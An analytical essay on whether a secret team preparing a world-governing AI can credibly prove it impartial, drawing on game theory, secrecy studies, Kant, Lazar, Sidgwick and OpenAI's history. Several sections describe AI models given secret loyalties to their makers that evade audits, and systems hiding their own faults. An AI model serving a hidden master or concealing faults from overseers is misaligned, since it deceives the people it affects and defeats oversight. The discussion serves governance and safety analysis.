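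A team might refuse an inspection. The economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If inspection were free and safe, every team that believed in its AI would accept it, so a refusal would show that the team did not. But an honest team may refuse because it fears theft, and a dishonest team can give the same excuse. Suppose that of 1,000 teams, 700 have an impartial AI, 200 mistakenly believe they do, and 100 are lying. If half the honest teams and 90% of the dishonest ones refuse, 350 of the 540 refusals come from teams with an impartial AI. A refusal then lowers confidence that a team's AI is impartial only from 70% to 65%.

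*Security Classification of Information*, a study of official secrecy, describes government officials who use the same excuse. They claim inside knowledge, refuse to share it, and say that anyone who had it would agree with them. Citizens, and often most of Congress, then have only the officials' word to go on. The study warns that this can make a government lose credibility, and mentions unnecessary secrecy in the 1950s and 1960s about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests.

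### An AI that secretly serves someone

The worst lie the team could tell would be about whom the AI will serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) names this danger. An AI has a *secret loyalty* if somebody has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a state, a company or a single executive, without telling its users, its auditors or the other people it affects. Researchers had also discussed the danger in 2025, in work on how small groups might use AI to seize power.

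A secret loyalty to the chief executive of the company that built it could influence everything a world-governing AI does or only a few decisions. The AI might treat everyone alike for years and make an exception only when somebody threatened the executive's control of the company. Most people would never see it behave unfairly, and by the time it did, they could no longer replace it.

Kwon and colleagues distinguish secret loyalties from open ones. If a company's published rules told its AI to favour the company, customers, competitors and governments could object. They cannot object to a loyalty they don't know about, so someone has to find it by examining the AI. This is hard. Researchers have built simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors failed to detect them by questioning the models. Kwon and colleagues still think the problem is manageable, partly because a secret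 loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. Inspectors can list likely beneficiaries and look for signs that the AI treats them differently from similar people.

An AI can also favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the 2026 paper, xAI called this unintended and said it emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but outsiders could not have known that from the answers alone. They could at least see the behaviour because xAI had released the model, whereas nobody outside the 500-person team can use that team's AI.

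### What a check would have to establish

Outsiders would need to know four things to confirm the impartiality claim. The table shows what they would have to see and how a thief or rival could use the same information.

| What outsiders need to know | What they would have to see | How others could use it |
|---|---|---|
| What goals the team wrote down | The text of the AI's rules | Almost useless for building or stealing an AI, though it reveals the plan to hostile governments |
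| Whether training produced those goals | The AI itself, its training data and records of how the team trained it | A thief could copy the weights, and a rival could copy the methods |
| Who can change the goals | Access rights, the launch procedure and the chain of command | A spy or plotter would learn whom to bribe or threaten |
| Whether the inspected model is the one that will run | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and a way to compare it at launch | Little, unless the comparison reveals where the machines are |

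A team could show inspectors an impartial AI and launch a different one. Inspectors can detect the switch by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two AIs. A digital fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from an AI's weights. It changes if anyone alters the weights, but a thief cannot reconstruct the weights from it.

Most of this information would be of little use to competitors. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo argues that a developer's *safety case*, its written argument that the AI is safe, would not help rivals work faster. He also expects project leaders and the White House to exaggerate the harm that disclosure would do.

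But the dangerous information is also what outsiders need most. Suppose they are 80% sure that training produced the written goals and 95% sure that the team would pass each of the other three checks. If the four are independent, their confidence in the whole claim is about 69%. Confirming the other three, which are safer to disclose, would raise it only to 80%. The remaining doubt is about what the AI learned, and outsiders can reduce it only if someone they trust examines the AI closely.

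### Why an honest team could be wrong

Even a completely honest team would have trouble judging its own AI. Bostrom argues that developers get more feedback about an AI's capability than about its safety. They can check whether their AI can write a program by running the program, but they may get no clear answer about whether the AI is safe before a disaster. An optimistic team will therefore find out that it has overrated the AI's abilities sooner than it finds out that it has overrated the AI's safety.

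Impartiality is even harder to test, because the only complete test of how an AI would govern the world is to let it govern, and the team can't undo a failed launch. Kokotajlo compares AI developers with SpaceX engineers, who simulate every flight using well-understood physics and still see rockets explode, then correct the simulation and try again. AI developers know much less about how training produces goals than those engineers know about physics, and he worries that some faulty systems would try to hide their faults.

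Kokotajlo lists several ways developers could sincerely believe in an AI that does not do what they want. It might have learned extra goals, behave as intended only in conditions like those of its training, or understand a word differently from its makers. Suppose the staff, mostly well-educated English speakers, wrote thousands of examples of what it means to give everyone's wishes equal standing, and without noticing treated clearly argued wishes as more serious than badly expressed ones. The AI would learn to do the same. When the staff checked its decisions, they would see nothing wrong because they share the bias. A farmer whose wishes the AI had discounted might see the problem at once.

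Bostrom suggests that secrecy may hold back safety more than capability, though he concedes that at first glance it might hold back both equally, since it also stops outsiders from making the AI more powerful. Outsiders can correct the team's optimism, and they may be more willing to work on safety because everyone benefits from it, whereas the developer has private reasons to work on capability. He mentions a possible example of outsiders correcting insiders in the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, where the flu researchers who did the experiments and outside epidemiologists debated whether the work was wise.

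These arguments are plausible, but Bostrom offers them as speculation, without measurements to support them. He also notes that safety research might be harder to divide among many people than capability research, in which case outside helpers would speed it up less.

### A few dozen judges

Kokotajlo expects that in a secret project, only a few dozen people would work on making the most advanced systems trustworthy and checking whether they are. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously and which remedies are worth their drawbacks. He imagines, for example, that the specialists propose retraining the AI so that they can monitor its thoughts. The leaders would have obvious reasons to refuse, since retraining would take time and money and make the AI less powerful, and the AI already seems to behave well.

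A fault therefore gets dealt with only if a specialist notices it and the leaders act on the warning. Suppose the AI has a hidden fault that each specialist has a 1% chance of noticing, independently of the others. With 30 specialists, the chance that at least one notices it is 26%. If the leaders act on half of correct warnings, the chance that they deal with the fault is 13%. With 300 specialists, the chance that someone notices rises to 95%, but the chance that the leaders act rises only to 48%, because enlarging a secret team would not make its leaders more willing to listen.

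Publicity could help with both problems, because more people would look for faults and leaders would find it harder to ignore the faults that turned up. Kokotajlo admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, but he thinks the debate beforehand would include a much wider range of views. It might also include many false alarms, and the simple calculation doesn't include the time the team would spend on them.

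In his essay *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had headed an industrial research laboratory, argued that secrecy also damages people's judgment over time. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from *cherished errors*, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at conferences and in journals. In a secret project, critics can't take the dispute outside, so it becomes an office power struggle that the more senior side usually wins.

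The 500-person team could easily be attached to an error. Suppose its chief scientist invented the method that is meant to make the AI impartial, and a junior engineer finds that it does not work. If the engineer is right, the scientist loses her reputation and the company may lose its lead. In an open project, the engineer could publish the result and let other specialists decide, but in a secret one she would have to convince the scientist's own colleagues.

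Kantrowitz thought this kind of corruption spreads gradually, as people see that hiding mistakes helps their careers and carries little risk. He therefore accepted that secrecy can work briefly in an organization newly formed for an emergency, such as the scientific bodies that the United States created for the Second World War. Their members still had the habits of open science. The team needs only six more months, but it has a weaker claim to this exception because it works inside an existing company and may have kept secrets for years before it had a working AI.

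Kantrowitz's main evidence comes from cryptography, the study of codes. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected to public research in the field because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz concluded that the agency expected a handful of mathematicians working in the open to find things that whole secret programmes abroad would miss, and he asked why American secret programmes would not miss things too. The history of the field partly contradicts him. The agency and IBM knew about a powerful code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, more than ten years before academics published it. Many companies also develop successful products in secret with no obvious decline in their judgment, although customers eventually test those products, and a company whose product fails can try again.

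Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness. His essay describes how secrecy could protect bad decisions, but does not measure how often this happens or how fast it gets worse.

### Good intentions and the most optimistic team

Another problem arises when several groups could each launch a world-governing AI. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that people who all mean well can still do harm too often if any one of them can act alone.

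Suppose launching an AI would in fact be bad for the world, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each laboratory estimates the value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low and has a standard deviation of 1. It launches if its estimate is above zero, so it launches wrongly if its error is greater than 1. With normally distributed errors, the chance *p* of this is about 16%. If *N* laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one launches is

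*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The chance that at least one laboratory makes a positive estimate is 16% with one laboratory, 50% with four and 82% with ten, even though none of the laboratories is selfish and their estimates are not biased. The average of their estimates would probably be negative, but the decision depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many is usually too high. Real laboratories use similar methods and read the same research, so they share some errors, and ten might behave more like four or five independent ones.

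A careful laboratory can allow for this problem without talking to the others. Its decision to launch makes a difference only if all the others have judged the launch harmful, so it should estimate the launch's value on that assumption. In an example where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the initiative's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four laboratories and a true value of −1, this rule cuts the chance of a wrong launch from 50% to about 9%. If the true value were +1, the chance that at least one laboratory launches would still be 94%.

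But a laboratory can apply the rule only if it has some idea how many others could launch, and secret projects hide that from each other. Sharing evidence and voting would work better, but both require projects to know about each other. A vote among those able to launch would still be biased, because people who thought the idea was bad may never have developed the ability. The 500-person team has the same problem, because people who disliked its plan probably turned down the job or left, so even a unanimous vote of its staff would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

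The same reasoning applies to outside checking. If every inspector has to approve the AI, the most pessimistic one decides. Suppose launching has a value of +1 and five inspectors judge it with the same errors as the laboratories. All five would approve in only 42% of cases, while a majority would approve in 97%. If the value were −1, a majority would approve in only 3%. A majority vote of competent inspectors therefore prevents most bad launches without giving each inspector a veto.

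Revealing a secret can also be rash. In the late 1970s, staff at a magazine called *The Progressive* figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, because they believed secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. The governments that knew the secret, thought to be only four, had all chosen to keep it. Any of the team's 500 employees could likewise decide to publish its methods, and the most worried or most mistaken of them might do so even if nearly everyone else thought it harmful.

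Bostrom and colleagues discuss a difficult case for their own argument. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, so a rule of deferring to them would have kept the papers secret. One answer is to include outsiders in the imaginary vote, since many of them would have wanted to know. An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty in the team's AI could reason the same way. She could also reveal the loyalty without publishing the weights or methods, which would warn the public while giving thieves very little.

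### Debate inside a closed project

A conscientious team might reply that outsiders would make its judgment worse, and Bostrom accepts that less careful outsiders could dilute the efforts of a group that is exceptionally altruistic and careful about safety. The 500-person team might have spent years thinking about impartial government, while its new critics included competitors who wanted to delay it and politicians who wanted special treatment for their own voters. But Bostrom adds that most groups will think they are exceptional whether or not they are. A team can't establish that it is exceptional by examining its own motives, so outsiders would have to examine the team to find out. The risk that outsiders will dilute good work is also a better reason to choose inspectors carefully than to have none.

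The team could also point out that people inside a secret project can argue with each other. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, employed many of the best physicists in the West. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings for them to discuss problems from across the laboratory, although the army would have preferred to keep them apart. When Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, other physicists checked the calculations, argued about them and correctly concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments within AI projects, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because nobody has a theory of the goals an AI acquires in training that is as reliable as nuclear physics.

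In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb that it expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. The bomb released about 15 million, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody knows whether outside physicists would have caught the error, but few of them had the chance because the work was secret. The designers learned of their error within seconds of the explosion, whereas an AI with a slight bias towards its makers might govern for years before anyone noticed.

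Free discussion inside Los Alamos also weakened security, because it let the spy Fuchs learn about much more than his own work. Dividing the 500-person team into compartments to stop a spy like him would also leave fewer of its members able to find each other's mistakes.

Internal debate, however good, does not show outsiders that the team is honest. The team could tell them that its engineers argued for months and that the doubters changed their minds, but a dishonest team would say the same, and so would a team that had dismissed its doubters.

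## Whether it is wrong to prepare a world government in secret

Suppose the 500-person team is honest and its AI is impartial and safe. The AI will prevent wars, protect everyone's basic interests and give its makers nothing extra. The people it will govern have nothing to fear from it, though they can't know that. They might still complain that nobody asked them. Whether they would be right depends on whether a good aim can excuse hiding a plan from the people it affects, an old question in political philosophy.

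### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such plans in the second appendix to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). It applies to a *maxim*, the rule a person acts on, including their purpose. In the translation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". Kant reasoned that if I have to hide my maxim because admitting it would turn everyone against me, their opposition can only come from an injustice that threatens them all. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour that divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, other small states would unite against it, so the policy is unjust. Passing the test does not show that a maxim is just.

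To apply the test, the team first writes down its maxim, perhaps as "We will build an AI that can govern the world and put it in charge without asking anyone, because it will treat everyone alike." The maxim clearly affects other people's rights, since the AI would make the rules they live under. The team then imagines announcing it now, six months before launch. Governments would try to stop the project because they would lose the final say over their own countries. Many citizens would support their governments, some of the staff might resign, and the plan would probably fail.

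The last step is to ask whether everyone would object, and why. Some people would welcome the AI, especially those living under brutal governments. But Kant seems to have had in mind how an ideally rational public would respond, and even people who liked the AI could object to strangers choosing a ruler for them. The maxim therefore seems to fail. By contrast, the team could announce another of its maxims, "We lock up our weights so that nobody can steal them," without making the weights any easier to steal.

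The team might answer that it is doing the world a great favour. But Kant held that benevolence is a conditional duty and respect for people's rights an unconditional one, so anyone who wants the satisfaction of doing good must first make sure they have violated nobody's rights.

### Harmless plans that fail and unjust plans that pass

The legal philosopher David Luban examined the test in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes several criticisms of the test from his article. One is that announcing a plan can make it fail even if the plan is good. If the police announce that they will raid the local mafia on Tuesday, they will find nobody at home, but that doesn't make the raid unjust.

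A defender of Kant can restate the maxim more generally. The police can openly say that they sometimes raid criminals without warning. But Kant doesn't say how general a maxim should be, and almost any maxim passes the test if it is worded vaguely enough. The team could announce that it "pursues a legitimate aim and keeps confidential whatever would endanger it", and nobody would protest. The police leave out the date of a raid, which matters only to the people they want to arrest, while the team leaves out the fact that an AI will govern everybody. A fair version of the test would require the maxim to include whatever the people affected have most reason to care about.

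Powerful people can also announce unjust plans without risk to themselves. Kant accepted this, writing that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death, and that nobody with decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans. Because rebels do have to conceal theirs, Kant concluded that rebellion is wrong even against a tyrant, a view few people today would share.

The team's maxim fails the test now, because announcing it would prompt governments to act against the team. The day after launch, when nobody can stop the AI, the team could announce the same maxim safely and it would pass, even though the plan would be no more just than before.

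Luban suggested a repair, in which a plan's need for secrecy counts against it only if the people who would stop it if they knew have morally good grounds, at least in part. The mafia have no such grounds, so the raid is acceptable. The team's opponents would have mixed reasons. A thief wants the AI for himself, a rival laboratory wants to finish first, and a dictator wants to go on ruling, but these motives don't show that the plan is unjust. An elected government might also want to keep its power, but it could add that its citizens have a right to choose who governs them. A citizen could make the same objection on her own behalf.

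The team could answer her by asking for permission, but not by explaining how well the AI will govern, which isn't her complaint. If the team's maxim were "We will build this AI and launch it only if the world agrees", the remaining opposition to a safe AI would come mostly from thieves, rivals and dictators, and the plan would pass the repaired test.

The repair, however, assumes that we already know which grounds for opposition are good, so it can't prove that people have a right to choose who governs them, which needs a separate argument.

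### Power that people can check

Lazar (2022) deals directly with AI in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He thinks those who govern must use their power for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it at all. Using it in the right way includes keeping to limits and known rules, and letting people challenge decisions. We have assumed that the team's AI meets the first condition perfectly. Lazar denies that this is enough, or that competence gives anyone a right to rule. He thinks only the people governed can give that right, through democratic procedures.

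He then argues that power of this kind has to be public, meaning that any reasonably competent member of the community can find out whether those in power meet the second and third conditions. In one of his examples, a town decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She is a constable but can't show it, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey. The team's AI would be in a weaker position, since nobody appointed it, even in secret.

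Lazar compares authorizing a government to giving consent. People have hardly agreed to something if they don't know what it is, and they must be able to change their minds. This second condition is a problem for any world-governing AI that nobody can switch off, because voters could never withdraw their approval, even if the team had told everyone everything and won a worldwide vote.

He also says that those in power owe an explanation to the whole political community, not just to the individuals a decision affects. He doesn't require them to explain each decision, as long as they can explain how the system makes decisions well enough for citizens to judge its legitimacy. This wouldn't require the team to publish the AI's weights, since an ordinary citizen would learn nothing from them.

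Someone could object that a government might be legitimate even if nobody can tell that it is, just as a person can be the rightful heir to a house even if the only copy of the will is lost. Lazar replies that being equals is a relationship that depends partly on how the people in it understand it. He thinks that if I can't tell whether you treat me as an equal, you don't. This seems too strong, because a hospital that treats patients strictly in order of need treats them equally even if they can't see the list. But patients can usually complain to someone who can see it, and nobody could do that with a secret world government.

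The philosopher John Rawls also made publicity a condition of justice, meaning that people should know the rules of their society, know that everyone else knows them, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought principles of justice should not depend on anyone's ignorance, should be clear enough for people to tell what they require, and should let people check whether others are complying. The team could meet the first requirement on launch day by publishing the AI's rules. The other two are harder to meet with an AI that follows CEV, because people can't independently work out what a better-informed humanity would want and so couldn't check the AI's decisions against it. Rawls objected to principles that distribute welfare for a similar reason, since nobody can measure welfare accurately.

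The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls asked for too much. He gave the example of Britain during the Second World War, when justice required people to "do their bit" and a sincere effort was enough, though nobody could say exactly how much that was. Defenders of Rawls can reply that a vague standard is acceptable when people give up little compared with what everyone gains. Under CEV, people would give up the final say over their laws, and they would probably disagree about whether that was a small sacrifice.

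### Preparing is not yet governing

These arguments concern people who already govern, but the team is still testing an AI in a locked building. People have often prepared governments in private. The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors. One of them, James Madison, explained that this made it easier to change their minds, because they would have felt bound to defend positions they had taken in public. They even went beyond their instructions, which were to revise the existing Articles of Confederation.

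But the public knew that the convention was meeting. The delegates then published their draft, and it had no force until conventions in nine of the thirteen states had approved it after months of public argument. Most adults had no vote, so this was poor consent by modern standards. Still, the secrecy didn't take away anyone's chance to refuse. The team's secrecy would take it away, because it would last until nobody could refuse. If the team planned to work in private and then ask for consent, its secrecy would be much easier to defend.

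Lazar accepts that a sufficiently good end could justify undemocratic means, provided that no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, though he thinks the people overruled would still have a complaint. The team could argue that a careless rival will cause a disaster if it catches up. That might justify hiding anything that would help the rival, such as the team's methods. It would justify hiding the project's purpose from the public only if revealing it would let the rival win.

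### Sidgwick and the enlightened few

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known argument on the other side in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Some acts do good only if they remain rare. A particular lie might make everyone happier, but if people generally believed such lies were right, they would lie too often and trust would disappear. So it could be right to tell the lie in secret and wrong to defend it in public. Sidgwick contrasted this with remaining unmarried. That would also be disastrous if everyone did it, but society can openly permit it because most people want to marry anyway.

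He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". People would be on their guard if they knew that utilitarians thought this way.

The team could use the same reasoning. If it openly defended the principle that a group with an impartial AI may put that AI in charge without asking, other groups would apply the principle to themselves, including some that wrongly believed their AI was impartial. It would therefore be better for the team to act on the principle and never mention it.

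In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick, arguing that his conclusion seems to follow from consequentialism, the broader view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. Secrecy can change an act's consequences and therefore whether the act is right. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to hold that something besides consequences matters. Brad Hooker, one of the philosophers they criticized, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He had accepted that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement, meaning that people can teach them and use them to justify their behaviour to one another.

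Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to a society divided between an elite that knows the real reasons for the rules and a majority that follows the rules without knowing those reasons. A colonial governor might sincerely have wanted to help the people he ruled, but they could not dispute reasons he never gave them. In the team's case, 500 people would know reasons that were hidden from about eight billion.

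Luban made the more practical point that even if only a few people are wise, the few in charge are not necessarily the wise ones. Whether they are depends on how they were chosen. An AI company hires researchers mainly because they are good at building AI, which does not show that they are better than other people at deciding how humanity should be governed.

Sidgwick's argument also fits the team less well than it fits the liar. The liar has to stay silent because other people will keep having opportunities to lie. A world-governing AI could prevent anyone from launching another, so imitation would be a danger only until launch. Sidgwick was also thinking of acts that stay hidden, but people would probably notice a new world government. They would then learn that its founders had thought it right to deceive them, and a utilitarian would have to count the resulting fear and resentment as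 harms.

Belief in secret morality can also do harm before anyone acts on it. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, noted that Singer had come to recommend giving roughly 10% of income to charity, much less than utilitarianism appears to require. Caplan suspected that Singer was understating his real view because the truth would put people off. Caplan may be wrong, but it is hard to see how Singer could prove it, since one would expect him to deny it either way. If outsiders knew that the team accepted Sidgwick's argument, they would have the same reason to doubt everything it said about its AI.

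### Policies that citizens would approve if they knew

The political scientist Dennis Thompson looked for a middle position in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). As Chinen summarizes his argument in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009), democracy requires officials to answer for their policies, but some policies work badly or not at all once they are public. Citizens might well agree to such policies "if they had the opportunity" (Thompson, quoted by the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, 2018), but they can't agree to policies they have never heard of.

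CEV can make this problem look easier than it is, because it is a theory of what people would want. The team could instruct the AI to work out first whether humanity, on reflection, would accept its rule, and to switch itself off if not. Doctors reason similarly when they operate on an unconscious patient who would surely want to live. But they aren't allowed to rely on this reasoning when the patient is awake and can answer, however confident they are of the answer. Humanity can answer too, though asking would be slow and might put the project at risk.

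Thompson proposed lifting secrecy just enough for citizens to hold officials to account. One way is to make the secrecy temporary. For example, the police can publish the details of a raid the next day, and citizens can then judge whether it was justified. But citizens can't judge an action while it is secret, and officials can be tempted to extend the secrecy.

Another way is to make secrecy partial. Thompson gave three examples. Courts accept some excuses based on ignorance of the law, while the public goes on hearing that ignorance is no excuse. Under "don't ask, don't tell", the American armed forces let gay people serve as long as they kept their sexuality secret. And it can be better not to reveal embarrassing facts about politicians' private lives that have no bearing on policy. None of these resembles a plan to replace every government, and Thompson thought partial secrecy had limits.

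He therefore also required *second-order publicity*, which means openness about what kinds of thing are kept secret, by whom and why, while the contents stay secret. Citizens and their representatives must be able to debate whether a secret serves democratic discussion. Otherwise, only the people who benefit from a secret would decide whether it was justified. For example, the police meet the requirement when a legislature openly debates and passes a law on unannounced raids.

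Thompson recognized that this doesn't always work. In some cases, the controversial part of a policy is specific to that case, officials can't reveal it without ruining the policy, and the effects are irreversible. In others, even a general discussion would reveal too much. The team's plan matches the first description almost exactly. Citizens could thoroughly debate whether AI companies may keep dangerous methods secret without knowing that one company meant to replace their governments in six months. No court could overrule the AI after the launch, whereas a court can release and compensate the suspects after a bad raid.

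Thompson saw only two options for such cases. Trusted representatives can examine the policy in private, or the public can debate it in general terms. He thought neither usually provides enough accountability. The team would also have trouble finding the right representatives. Mokrosinska argues that the people's right to know and the state's right to keep secrets have the same origin, because citizens authorize a government to draw the line between them. Nobody has authorized the team to draw that line. A national legislature could authorize the team on behalf of its own citizens, but the AI would also govern people in other countries.

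### What the team could announce

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) classifies secrets by how aware people are that they exist. Photographs of prisoner abuse are a *shallow* secret if citizens know that an agency is withholding them, and a *deep* secret if citizens have no idea that the agency has any such evidence. Most secrets fall somewhere between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. Some deep secrets are innocent, such as a surprise birthday party, but Pozen concludes that deep state secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. People who know that something is being withheld can demand to see it, or vote for someone who will, but people who don't suspect anything can't defend themselves.

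Under Thompson's rule, the team could turn its project from a deep secret into a shallow one. The table shows how it could do this without helping a thief.

| What the team would announce | What would stay secret |
|---|---|
| It wants to build an AI that governs the world impartially | How the AI works |
| It hides its weights, code and methods because others could steal them | The weights, code and methods, and where they are |
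| It never says how far it has got, because the news could start a race | Whether it has a working AI |
| Who decides what to hide, who can review their decisions, and when they expire | The material under review |

The third row has a precedent. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because either answer would reveal what they want to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as compatible with publicity as long as citizens can discuss the permitted grounds for refusal and somebody checks how agencies use them. But the refusal has to be routine, so the team's company should have adopted the rule long before it had anything to hide. If the company had published its progress for years and fell silent on the day the AI worked, the silence would give it away, just as the missing papers on nuclear fission did in 1942.

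If a project announced its plan but not its launch date, citizens might put off doing anything about it because they wouldn't know whether the launch was six months or ten years away. The announcement would therefore have to include a promise not to launch without their agreement.

The first row would harm the team most, because it would provoke the opposition the team most fears. Much of that opposition would come from people defending their right to choose who governs them, so by Luban's standard the team isn't entitled to avoid it by keeping quiet.

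A team could justifiably hide even its existence if, for example, it worked under a dictator who would certainly seize the AI and use it to rule the world. His opposition to the project would have no moral basis, and Chinen points out that oppressed groups have often needed secrecy to organize. The team would still owe the rest of the world an explanation before launch, when it could give one safely. Secrecy is also easier to excuse in early research. A few people who privately investigate whether such an AI is possible take no choice away from anyone, since the world could still stop them later.

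Neither excuse is open to the 500-person team if it works in a democracy and has already finished its AI. Every month it hides the project, people lose a month in which they could have refused. Hiding it until launch would wrong them, even if most would have agreed, unless telling them would itself cause a disaster.

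## What AI laboratories disclose and withhold

No company says it is building an AI to govern the world, so there is no record of how such a project handles its secrets. But the leading AI laboratories face some of the same pressures as the 500-person team. Thieves want their weights, rivals watch their progress, and outsiders have to take their word for much of what they do. The laboratories' conduct shows how companies respond to these pressures, but not how the team would, because a team that planned to replace every government would have much more to hide.

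### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer that began open and later became closed. Its founders' emails have become public, partly through a lawsuit by one of them, Elon Musk, so outsiders can compare what the founders planned with what they announced.

Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected its work to surpass human intelligence and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He thought many AIs could keep a malicious user in check, much as most people together contain the few bad ones, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest. The founders offered openness as a protection against anything like a singleton. Two months later, Musk complained in an email about the "one mind to rule the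 world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's laboratory. He feared DeepMind as a competitor and gave no evidence for this description.

The founders had already planned exceptions in private. Altman wrote to Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. That month he also suggested that OpenAI use its technology "for the good of the world", and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide what this meant in unclear cases. Three weeks before the launch, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

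Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that its founders feared a Dr. Evil, who would use AI for bad ends, when they should have feared a Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother with safety tests. Dr. Good tests her AI for as long as necessary, so she can finish first only if she has a lead. If she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing. The least careful developer then decides when the AI is switched on. As in the unilateralist's curse, the danger grows with the number of groups that can launch an AI on their own, and publishing the code increases that number.

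Alexander's argument depends on the assumptions that AI will go from weak to superhuman very quickly and will be hard to control. He granted that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and stays manageable. Even then he doubted that it was worth much, because a government could break up or regulate a company that grew too powerful. If a company secretly took over the world, he would regret the loss of constitutional government, but he thought this nowhere near as bad as human extinction. The 500-person team could use Alexander's argument as a defence, but only if it is Dr. Good, and outsiders cannot tell a careful laboratory that publishes nothing from a careless one.

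So far, AI has improved over years rather than weeks. Anyone who wanted to misuse published methods has also needed expensive computers, which has kept the number of dangerous groups small. But the danger grows as AI becomes more capable. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, AIs have become so good at hacking that some people want to ban open weights. Defenders of open weights reply that criminals will get them anyway and that everyone else can use them for protection.

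### How OpenAI closed

On 2 January 2016, when OpenAI was three weeks old, a correspondent sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour and did not dispute the reasoning. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

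The public learned of this exchange eight years later, when OpenAI (2024) published it to show that Musk, who was by then suing the company, had agreed. In the text of its post, OpenAI left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, which appears in a copy of the emails that a user called sdan (2024) put online. In the omitted part, Sutskever thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

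Yudkowsky had likewise wanted openness in 2000 mainly because it would bring in labour. A promise to publish attracts researchers whether or not its makers mean to keep it, so OpenAI's promise was weak evidence of what the company would do later. But the founders didn't hide their doubts completely. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in a draft answer to a fact-checker at *Wired* that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous.

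Sutskever's definition of openness does not require a laboratory to disclose what outsiders would need to check its claims. The 500-person team could adopt this definition and promise that everyone will benefit from impartial government, while keeping secret how the AI works.

Competition was another reason to publish less. In January 2018 a correspondent whose name OpenAI later removed warned Musk by email that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google and still did its research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free". In the charter it published a few months later, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but did not give competition as a reason. It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

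The charter also promises that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Typically, this would apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to know how far the other project had got and what its makers wanted. The 500-person team would easily meet the timing condition, but as long as it stays secret, it can't get this help and has to treat OpenAI as another rival.

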